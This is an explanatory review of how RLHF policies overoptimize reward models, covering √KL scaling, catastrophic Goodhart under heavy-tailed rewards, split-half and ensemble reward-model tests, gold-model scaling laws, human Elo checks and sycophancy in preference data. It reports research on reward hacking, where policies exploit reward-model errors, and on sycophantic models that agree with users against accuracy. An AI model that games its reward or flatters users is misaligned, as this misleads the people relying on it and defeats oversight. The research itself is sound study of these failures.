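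The researchers also hoped to use the line to tell whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only makes it favour some of the things it could already do. They called the question subtle and perhaps ill-defined, and proposed treating behaviour as something the model could already do while reward stays linear in √KL. The later results count against this test. Best-of-n sampling only selects from what the initial policy writes, so it teaches the model nothing. Yet its reward is nearly linear in √KL when scores are normally distributed and curves upwards when they are exponentially distributed. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the tails of the score distribution, even when the model learns no new skills.

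The test can also fail in the other direction. A policy may fall on the line at 50 nats while giving answers that the initial policy would produce about once in 10^21 attempts. Such answers are "existing behaviour" only in the sense that the initial policy gave them a nonzero probability, which is true of the answers from any policy with a finite KL divergence.

Bai and colleagues also wondered whether the relation could be extended by replacing √KL with a distance measured along the curved space of possible policies. This distance would add up many small changes between the starting and final policies instead of comparing only those two. Researchers have kept using √KL as a convenient scale. *SCAR* (2025), which proposes a way to divide the reward among the parts of an answer, plots reward against √KL for a task that controls the sentiment of film reviews. Its method earns more reward than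 standard RLHF at the same divergence. This is a sound use of the plot because it compares how efficiently two methods raise the same score.

### When a tiny divergence buys an enormous score

The ceiling disappears if the initial policy's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a policy can then reach any average score, however high, at any divergence above zero, however small.

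The construction slightly raises the probability of extreme answers. Suppose a policy gives answers that score above t with probability c/t. These answers alone contribute at least c to the average score. The policy's KL divergence from the original is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of these answers has risen. If scores are normally distributed, that logarithm grows like t², so the divergence grows like t. The logarithm grows more slowly than t when the scores have heavy tails, and the divergence then shrinks towards zero as t increases.

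For example, let the probability of a score above t be 1/t³, for t of at least 1. The initial average is 1.5, and scores above 10,000 have a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand increases the average by about 15 points, or 17 standard deviations, with a divergence of only 0.02 nats. If scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by at most a fifth of a standard deviation. The same 15-point gain would require only about 0.0003 nats if it came from scores above a million.

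In this example, 999 in 1,000 answers are the same as before. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, the proxy reward has risen greatly while the true quality of the answers has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The usual penalty on KL divergence can't prevent it, because the divergence is almost zero.

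They also proved a more hopeful result. If a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This can fail if the error depends on quality. For example, mediocre answers might have large errors in both directions that average zero, while excellent answers have none. Selecting for ever higher scores then favours mediocre answers whose errors happen to be large and positive, and true quality stops improving.

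To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were harder to classify, but random text is a less realistic starting point than a chat model.

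They then searched directly for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02 points. With heavy tails, such a trick would have raised the score substantially while adding little divergence. The search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out heavy tails. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and they don't imply that the errors are independent of quality.

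The Anthropic lines are consistent with this explanation. If the policies had exploited a heavy tail, their scores would have risen much faster than in proportion to √KL. This is weak evidence about the preference models themselves, because PPO learns only from answers the policy generates, and these may never include a one-in-a-trillion answer with an extreme score.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose penalizing the Rényi divergence instead. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and initial probabilities. The Rényi divergence of order α averages that ratio raised to the power α − 1, then takes the logarithm of the average and divides by α − 1. As α approaches 1, it becomes the KL divergence. For α above 1, a rare answer whose probability has risen greatly counts for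 far more than it does in the KL divergence. In the example above, where one answer in a thousand had become a billion times as likely, the KL divergence was 0.02 nats, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 13.8 nats.

A limit on Rényi divergence provably restores a finite ceiling on the gain for many heavy-tailed scores, those whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, up to scale. Power laws such as 1/t³ fall more slowly, so the proof does not cover them. The ceiling includes a constant that remains when the divergence is zero, so it rules out unlimited gains but does not describe small ones closely.

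Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with a reward model trained on Anthropic's public helpful and harmless data. Since ordinary reward models tend to look light-tailed, they made the tails heavier by raising scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. Under a KL penalty, the training score kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and levelled off. They found a similar contrast between the penalties when a policy searched for nonsensical token sequences that a reward model would score highly.

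Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, and the experiments gave both penalties the same weight. Some of the added stability may therefore come from a stronger penalty overall. The judge was another reward model, so the results don't show what people would have preferred.

### A straight line for any score

The derivations don't depend on what the score measures. Suppose someone trained a policy to use the letter "e" as often as possible. Counts of a letter in answers of similar length are roughly normal, so the count could rise by at most an amount proportional to √KL. With an efficient policy, it would rise almost linearly with √KL, even as the answers became unreadable.

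A preference model's score tracks quality much better than a letter count does, but the plot of score against √KL can't be used to measure how much better. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed. If they have equal variance, then on average half of any gain in score from selecting high-scoring answers is real improvement. If the error has nine times the variance of quality, only a tenth is. The plot would be identical in both cases if the policies had the same total spread of scores.

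Mroueh's bound for the true reward subtracts a term for how far the proxy overestimates it, and a plot of PM scores does not show how large that term is. In the OpenAI experiments, the proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to √KL after the true score had begun to fall.

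## Testing trained policies with a second reward model

A rising PM score needs confirmation from something other than the preference model the policy trains against. Human raters can provide it, but each round takes time and money. Bai and colleagues therefore also used a cheaper check, based on the standard machine learning practice of training a model on one part of a data set and testing it on the rest.

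### Two preference models from one data set

Anthropic split the static comparisons into two halves of about 70,000 each and trained separate preference models (PMs) on each half. It then trained policies against a PM from the first half (the train PM) and scored them at intervals with PMs from the second half (the test PMs). If the train PM had learned a quirk by chance from its half of the data, exploiting that quirk should not raise a policy's score on the test PMs.

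The policies came from the two sets of runs behind the square-root plots. One set used a 52B train PM for every policy, and the other used a train PM of the same size as each policy. Test PMs of all seven sizes scored every policy, which gave 49 pairings per set. As in their test on high-scoring answers, the researchers first shifted all the models' scores to a common average.

In every case, the two scores were close early in training, but later the train PM gave higher scores. In the study's main example, the scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples. Bai and colleagues concluded that preference models become less robust and easier to exploit at higher scores.

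The figure of 150,000 samples is not a general limit on safe training. The cap of 32 tokens, or roughly 25 words, left little room for padding or elaborate formatting, so some ways of exploiting a preference model could hardly arise. But each preference model had only half the usual data, which lowers accuracy by about one percentage point according to the study's formula for helpfulness data and may have made the two models' scores separate earlier.

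Bai and colleagues also concluded that larger preference models (PMs) are more robust. Their evidence was that, after 200,000 samples, scores rose more steeply with policy size when the test PM was larger, so larger test PMs separated strong policies from weak ones more clearly. But this would happen even if no policy had exploited anything. A smaller PM is less accurate, so if it is well calibrated, it must make less confident predictions, which means smaller differences between scores. Shifting the scores to a common average doesn't correct for different spreads.

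Comparing the two sets of runs gives better evidence. Policies trained against small preference models (PMs) eventually scored worse on the 52B test PM than policies of the same size trained against the 52B train PM. But because the test PM was also 52B, it probably shared more errors with the 52B train PM than with the small ones, which would favour the policies trained against the 52B model.

### Errors that both preference models share

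Bai and colleagues call these experiments inconclusive because the train and test PMs may fail in the same way. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the scores are made up as follows:

train PM score = true quality + shared error + train PM's own error

test PM score = true quality + shared error + test PM's own error

Suppose all the parts are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. True quality has a variance of 1, and the shared error and each model's own error each have a variance of 0.5, so each score has a variance of 2.

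For answers that score 2 on the train PM, each part contributes to the score in proportion to its variance, so on average 1 point comes from true quality, 0.5 from the shared error and 0.5 from the train PM's own error. The test PM's score includes the same quality and shared error, but its own error averages zero because nothing selected for it. These answers therefore average 1.5 on the test PM. The gap between the two PMs' scores is 0.5 points, half the 1-point gap between the train PM's score and true quality.

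The next table keeps the total error variance at 1 and changes how much of it the two models share.

| Shared error variance | Average test PM score | Visible gap | Average true quality | Real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the two models agree perfectly although half of the reward is spurious. The visible gap depends only on the correlation between the two models' scores, and a high correlation can come from accuracy or from mistakes that both models share.

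In this example the gap is proportional to the score, so it would grow steadily from the start of training. In the Anthropic study, the curves stayed close together at first and separated later. This suggests that the two preference models initially rewarded the same changes, and that the policy then began producing answers on which their individual errors were larger. That pattern is consistent with distribution shift but not with a fixed amount of noise.

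Splitting the data exposes errors that come from having too few comparisons, but not errors that come from the raters or from how the researchers defined the task, because both halves share these. If crowdworkers prefer answers with broken web links, both preference models can learn to reward such answers.

The networks are another source of shared error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Helping or Herding?* that the Anthropic experiment may understate reward hacking (a policy's exploitation of errors in its reward model) because both preference models were built on base models with the same pretraining data. To see how much the starting network matters, the Google team pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Within each size, the models differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial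 parameters and the sample of training text. The team then finetuned each model five times for each of three tasks, one of which used Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons. This produced 25 reward models per task and size.

These reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest averaged 69.2% on Anthropic's data, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. They differed much more on answers that one of them had selected. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, other models finetuned from the same pretrained network scored its picks higher than models finetuned from a different network did. This held at every size. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

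Bai and colleagues' 52B train and test preference models presumably started from the same pretrained network, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separately pretrained models would be. The study's test models of other sizes started from different networks, but they also differed in accuracy, which makes any disagreement hard to interpret.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found signs that shared preference data can lead an evaluator to overrate policies. They evaluated their trained policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on that data. PaLM 2's judgments showed more cases than the larger reward model's in which a policy that had moved further from its starting point won less often.

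A general model from another company is not a fully independent judge, because such models also have many errors in common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two answers. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much statistical information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For a set of ten judges built from five open models, ρ was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

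Errors overlapped more among the strongest models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of the test pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, however, it made little difference whether models came from the same developer. The average correlation between frontier models was 0.42 across developers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

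These strong judges still make fewer errors in total, so a developer would usually do better with them than with weak ones. But if the only check is whether the judges agree, a larger share of their errors will go unnoticed. Looking for contradictions among the models' answers doesn't solve this because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, shared errors that are consistent with one another produce no contradictions.

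### Training against several reward models at once

If separately trained reward models make different mistakes, a developer can put several of them into the reward itself. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores:

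- take the mean
- take the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimization
- take the mean and subtract a multiple of the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization

Suppose five models score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all five score another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5, because of a single outlier that may be an error. Both cautious rules prefer the second answer. Taking the lowest score gives the first answer 1 and the second 1.5. Subtracting half the variance from the mean gives the first answer 0, because its variance is 4, and leaves the second at 1.5.

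These experiments used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, in place of human raters. It labelled the training comparisons and measured the true reward. The researchers also ran versions with 25% of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement among raters.

With best-of-n sampling, neither cautious rule led to any overoptimization, even at n = 12,500, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty, and a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final true reward.

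Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy trained on its mean score approaches the policy one would get from the average of all the reward models the training procedure could produce. Averaging helps because it cancels out random differences between the models, but it doesn't remove any bias they share.

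In the earlier example, averaging n preference models reduces the variance of their individual errors from 0.5 to 0.5/n but leaves the variance of their shared error at 0.5. The share of any gain in score that is real is 50% with one model and 62.5% with five, and it approaches 67% as n grows. Five models therefore provide most of the possible benefit, and at least a third of the gain is spurious however many are added.

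Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference data, and their results were less favourable than those of Coste and colleagues. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked best. On a summarization task with the largest reward models, best-of-n summaries chosen by the mean score of such an ensemble beat the initial policy's 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in finetuning and 85.3% for single models. But the ensembles also had errors in common, and reinforcement learning exploited them:

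- In training for helpfulness, the proportion of answers in list form rose to about 50%, although it was only about 8% among both the preferred and the rejected answers in Anthropic's data.
- In training for summary quality, summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text.
- In training for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

Every member of each ensemble rewarded the change, so a cautious rule had no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policies had moved so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way. The split-half experiment would probably have missed the first two problems, because long lists and padded answers don't fit in 32 tokens and both preference models might have rewarded them anyway.

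### A larger reward model in place of people

These comparisons between fallible reward models cannot measure the true reward. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by defining one reward model's scores as the true reward. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model of Ouyang and colleagues. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimized policies against the proxies. Because gold scores are easy to compute, they could measure the true reward throughout optimization.

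The gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes how much the policy gains at first, and β describes how quickly further optimization erodes the gain. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold when d is very small, because its slope goes to infinity as d approaches zero.

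The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and it predicted the results well.

To find the peak for reinforcement learning, set the derivative of the gain to zero:

α − β ln d − β = 0

This gives

d = exp(α/β − 1)

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The gain there is βd, or about 1.8. By 148 nats the policy is no better than before training. Reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak to about 106 nats and raises the gain there to about 3.1. A fairly small improvement in a reward model's robustness can therefore allow much more training before the gain peaks.

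For best-of-n sampling, the same calculation puts the peak at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β).

Larger proxies were more robust. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted all the proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Policies therefore improved at about the same rate at first, regardless of proxy size, but those trained on larger proxies could be optimized further before their true reward declined. This supports Bai and colleagues' conclusion about larger preference models without relying on a fallible judge. However, the largest proxies had the same architecture as the gold model and half as many parameters, so they may have matched its scores more easily than a reward model of any size could match people's judgments.

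More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the proxies, while going over the same comparisons four times did not. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or data. Wen and colleagues later found that proxies with similar accuracy led to quite different policies, which is a reason not to rely on that evidence.

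The researchers had expected a larger policy to exploit the proxy faster, but policy size made little difference. The gold scores of the 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher gold score. The researchers tested only these two sizes, so the results are weak evidence about the behavior of much larger policies.

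A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off either. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The result is compatible with a theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues on fully optimized policies, in which the loss from using a flawed proxy can grow exponentially as the penalty gets weaker. Both a stronger penalty and early stopping keep the policy closer to its starting point.

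The researchers had no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, whose curve bent at low divergence in reinforcement learning and was slightly concave in best-of-n sampling. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against KL divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score.

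### Why the true reward falls

Gao and colleagues interpret their two coefficients using a classification from Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). It distinguishes four ways optimizing a proxy can break the proxy's connection with the goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the proxy is the goal plus noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then also selects for noise, as in the example with two preference models. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone.

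*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. For example, a reward model may learn to reward length because longer answers are better throughout its training data. A policy can then produce answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing one doesn't change the other. Informative answers tend to be long, but adding words to an answer doesn't make it more informative.

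*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when an agent with different goals deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might not hold for models that could.

If quality and noise are both normally distributed, regressional Goodhart alone can't explain why the gold score falls. In the example with two preference models, true quality averages half of the train PM's score, so it keeps rising with that score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall, and most of β, to extremal Goodhart. They attribute the initial difference between the slope of the proxy score and α to regressional Goodhart.

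Errors with heavy tails are another possible cause. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that if the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure. Selecting harder then makes the result worse, even though the relationship between the measure and the goal never changes. Kwa and colleagues found little sign of such tails in two open reward models, which makes this explanation less likely, but nobody has ruled it out for the models that Gao and colleagues used.

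These problems need different remedies. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat, since one can use Bayes's rule to discount high scores. In the earlier example, that would mean cutting every score in half. But a developer would need to know the variance of the errors, and comparing two preference models shows only the variance from errors they don't share. A developer who relied on that comparison would reduce a score of 2 to 1.5, when the correct figure is 1.

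Discounting by a fixed factor also can't correct extremal Goodhart, because the old data don't show how the reward model behaves on the new kind of answer. New comparisons can show this. Gao and colleagues calculated that repeated rounds of feedback would reduce the loss associated with β but not the loss from regressional Goodhart.

### How much a given number of comparisons can achieve

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues later derived one from a simplified model. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the limit on KL divergence in nats, and σ the standard deviation of the answers' true quality. Let p be the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Then the gain in true reward satisfies

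gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K is the same square-root ceiling that applies to reward and divergence in general. The limit from M comes from the number of answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even if the exact quality of each were known, a policy could do no better than choose the best one, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. Answers outside the data are average in expectation, because the model treats the qualities of different answers as independent.

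With p = 1 and 140,000 comparisons, about as many as in Anthropic's static data, the second term is 12.5 nats. The gain can then be at most 5.0σ, even if the policy moves further than 12.5 nats from the initial policy. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit only to 5.4σ, and doubling the 5.0σ limit would take about 3 × 10^21 comparisons.

These figures show how slowly more data helps in this model, but they don't mean Anthropic's policies should have stopped at 12.5 nats. Real reward models generalize from one answer to another, which this model represents only crudely through p. PPO also uses much of its divergence on changes that don't affect the score.

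To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score.

For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. But a curve in ln M, without the square root, explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the predicted form. With the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, the tests favoured the square root. The approximate pattern also held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. There is good evidence that the gain grows very slowly with the amount of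 data, but it is less certain that it follows the exact square-root form.

The law describes how high the true reward can get but not how it falls afterwards. In the theoretical model, the proxy can be each answer's expected quality given the data. Optimizing such a proxy further may stop raising the expected true reward but never lowers it. A fall like the one Gao and colleagues observed therefore requires a proxy that scores some answers higher than the data justify, as a trained network may do on unfamiliar answers.

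Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the ideal RLHF policy. They left human preferences and policy training with reinforcement learning to future work.

### When the gold model is wrong

All the experiments with a gold model assume that it is right. Researchers can use them to detect errors that the proxies share and the gold model lacks, but not the gold model's own errors, which the proxies learn from its labels.

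Suppose the shared error in the example with two preference models comes from the human choices used to train the gold model. Answers with a proxy score of 2 would then have an average gold score of 1.5, while their true quality would still average 1. The gold scores would therefore reveal only half of the gap between proxy score and true quality, the same half that the second preference model's scores revealed.

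Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using a simulated judge in place of people is the main limitation of their study. Human raters may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and a policy can exploit that too. They also note that reward models are substantially correlated with one another, so results from a simulated judge may not carry over to people.

One of their samples shows the problem. They gave a model the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a small proxy to select answers. The best of 10 was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and its gold score of −0.34 correctly reflected the proxy's mistake. The best of 30,000 was a long sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, so it counted as an improvement on the sponge.

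## Testing trained policies with human raters

A second reward model can repeat the first one's mistakes, so asking people is the more direct test. Bai and colleagues saved snapshots of their final online policies at intervals during training and had crowdworkers compare them in conversation. They then compared the resulting Elo scores with those predicted by their preference model (PM).

The workers judged that the policies had improved a good deal, but significantly less than predicted. To get the prediction, the researchers had each snapshot answer a set of held-out prompts, scored the answers with the PM, and converted the average gain into Elo points. This test covers only helpfulness, so it doesn't show how well the PM's harmlessness scores would have matched human judgments.

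### Where the missing Elo points went

Bai and colleagues suggest three causes, one of which is that the conversations differed. On the held-out prompts, a snapshot wrote only the final answer in a conversation that other models had written. In the live test, the two snapshots being compared had also written all the earlier assistant turns, and a worker typed the replies to them.

Differences between scores may also not add up. If A leads B by two points and B leads C by two, addition puts A four points ahead of C, a predicted win rate of 98%. The researchers expected the true lead to be smaller. Careless choices alone would be enough to shrink it. If workers click at random in one comparison out of ten, no model can win more than 95% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of just under three points.

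The remaining possibility is that the preference model overrates the trained policy's answers relative to human ratings, which is the robustness failure the study tested for.

To separate these causes, the researchers measured the same snapshots in four ways.

| Measurement | Conversations | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive PM prediction | Held-out prompts | Average PM score |
| Mean PM score on crowdworker data | Live test | Average PM score |
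| PM ranking on crowdworker data | Live test | Elo fitted to the PM's choice in each comparison |
| Crowdworker preferences | Live test | Elo fitted to people's choices |

Only the conversations change between the first two rows. The predicted gain shrank considerably, and Bai and colleagues concluded that distribution shift explains a significant proportion of the whole gap, though they don't give a percentage. They were surprised by its size. One plausible reason is that both snapshots in a live test continue from the same history. A weak snapshot can then build on turns that a stronger one wrote, which may improve its answers. A developer who watched only the training reward would have overestimated the progress, even if the PM had judged every answer correctly.

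Using the preference model's (PM's) choices instead of its average scores made little difference. This comparison checks whether the PM ranks answers correctly but exaggerates how much better one is than another.

The last step replaces the PM's choices with people's. Even a perfect PM would leave a gap here, so a gap alone doesn't show PM error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated PM scores a snapshot's answer two points above the initial model's in three of four comparisons, and two points below it in the fourth. The average lead is one point, or 174 Elo points. Counting the PM's choices gives a win rate of 75%, or 191 Elo points. But people agree with the PM in only 88% of these comparisons, so the snapshot wins 69% of their votes and leads by 139 Elo points, well below both PM-based figures.

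Averaging the PM's predicted probabilities, instead of counting its choices, would have avoided this problem. In the example, the average is 69%, which matches people's votes. The last step also can't distinguish PM error from scores based on people's votes that don't add up across comparisons, because a PM gives each answer a single number and so its own scores always add up.

It is fairly certain that the preference model's training-time scores overstated the gain and that a good part of the overstatement came from the change of conversations. It is much less certain how much of the rest was preference model error. The test also involved only two kinds of policy, one trained to be helpful and harmless and one trained only to be helpful.

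### Models against hired writers

Bai and colleagues also compared their models with human writers, whom they hired on Upwork, separately from their crowdworkers, to write nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. They then removed the final answer from each conversation and had each of their two best online models write 17 replacements. From each set they kept the answer the preference model ranked in the middle, so the comparison would not depend on a lucky sample.

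Crowdworkers preferred the helpful-and-harmless model's answer to the writer's 56% of the time, and the helpful-only model's answer 51% of the time. These leads, about 42 and 7 Elo points, imply that workers would find the helpful-and-harmless model more helpful than the helpful-only one. In the study's other helpfulness comparisons they preferred the helpful-only model, so the scores don't add up across pairs. The researchers attributed this to the writers' prompts, which differed from what workers usually typed, and drew the writers' Elo score as a wide band instead of a line.

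The researchers cautioned against reading too much into the result. They considered many of the prompts "softball questions", and few of the conversations seemed likely to give a person much practical value from an assistant. Some of the human writers' answers were also weak. One writer, asked to explain fracking, admitted not knowing exactly how it works and added a statistic about oil spills that the researchers considered arguably misleading. The model described the method and the dispute over it, and the researchers thought its answer might be better.

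The PM typically scored the models' answers higher than the writers'. Bai and colleagues say this may be largely because the policies overfit to the PM. The workers' votes make that plausible, since win rates of 56% and 51% correspond to leads of only about 0.24 and 0.04 PM points. The PM's unfamiliarity with human-written text may also have contributed, as with the false election answer.

### Mistakes that people don't notice

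Elo scores show how well the preference model (PM) matches human raters' judgments, but not whether those judgments are correct. If the raters and the PM both favour answers with dead links, a policy that adds such links will get higher Elo and PM scores.

Much of the disagreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers may do little harm. The largest preference model (PM) agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, which suggests that training on many workers' choices cancels some of their individual errors. It doesn't cancel errors that most workers share. If workers pick the worse answer in 40% of comparisons of some kind, a PM with enough data will still learn which answer is better, but if they pick it in 60%, more data will strengthen its preference for the worse answer.

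The "gaol" answer shows how easily raters could miss an error. A hired writer traced the word to the Old French "gayole" and the Medieval Latin "gabiola". The model gave "gaolie" and "gaolium", and added that people still sometimes use the word for low-security prisons. The model's answer reads just as well as the writer's. From this example, Bai and colleagues warned more generally that once errors become subtle enough, raters will no longer penalize them properly, and the model's incentives may stop matching what its designers want. They gave this as one reason not to rely on human feedback to make models honest.

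The warning was about the future as much as the present. In the same study, RLHF improved the larger models' results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer truthfully, so the raters' preference for honesty was still having some effect. The raters' instructions presumably contributed.

### Do raters reward agreement?

One shared error researchers can test for is a preference for answers that agree with the user. A model is called sycophantic if it agrees with users at the expense of accuracy. Perez, Ringer and colleagues demonstrated this behaviour in 2022 in RLHF models trained only for helpfulness. Their multiple-choice questions began with a user's description of themselves and their views, for example on politics or philosophy, and the models tended to choose the answer that user would favour. The result doesn't show what caused this tendency.

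In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a source of sycophancy in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and fitted a logistic regression that predicted people's choices from the labels. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as the 52-billion-parameter preference model. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also counted in an answer's favour.

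This analysis didn't separate sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did. The Meta team had a language model grade 18,060 examples from Anthropic's data for how far each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim warranted endorsement. In validation tests, the grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time. The preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points, with ties in the rest. The margin was 14.5 points for valid factual claims. For claims about morals or relationships, it was 3.4 points when the claim was invalid and 14.7 when it was contested.

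The raters mostly rewarded agreement where it was appropriate or at least defensible. A preference model may still learn the wrong lesson from their choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that data full of valid claims can teach a model that agreement in general earns reward. The model may not know enough to tell valid claims from invalid ones.

Other datasets show different results. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own prompts, the margin for invalid moral or interpersonal claims was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries to capture diverse values, it was −2.3 points. The bias seems to depend heavily on who the raters are and what they are asked to do.

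### When the false answer is the better written one

Sharma and colleagues also directly tested Anthropic's preference model for Claude 2, which had been trained partly on the 2022 helpfulness data. In each test, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. The preference model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a short, truthful correction 95% of the time. It did much better when the correction also explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

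These false answers were unusually likely to score well, because the researchers had sampled 4,096 of them for each misconception and kept the one that a related PM scored highest. The 95% figure is therefore better evidence of how the PM scores polished falsehoods against bare corrections than of how often it would reward a false answer in ordinary training.

Crowdworkers did the same task with the fuller corrections. Five workers judged each pair of responses, without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. When they chose wrongly, they had been misled, as Bai and colleagues had warned could happen. Flattery can't explain these errors, because the workers weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs.

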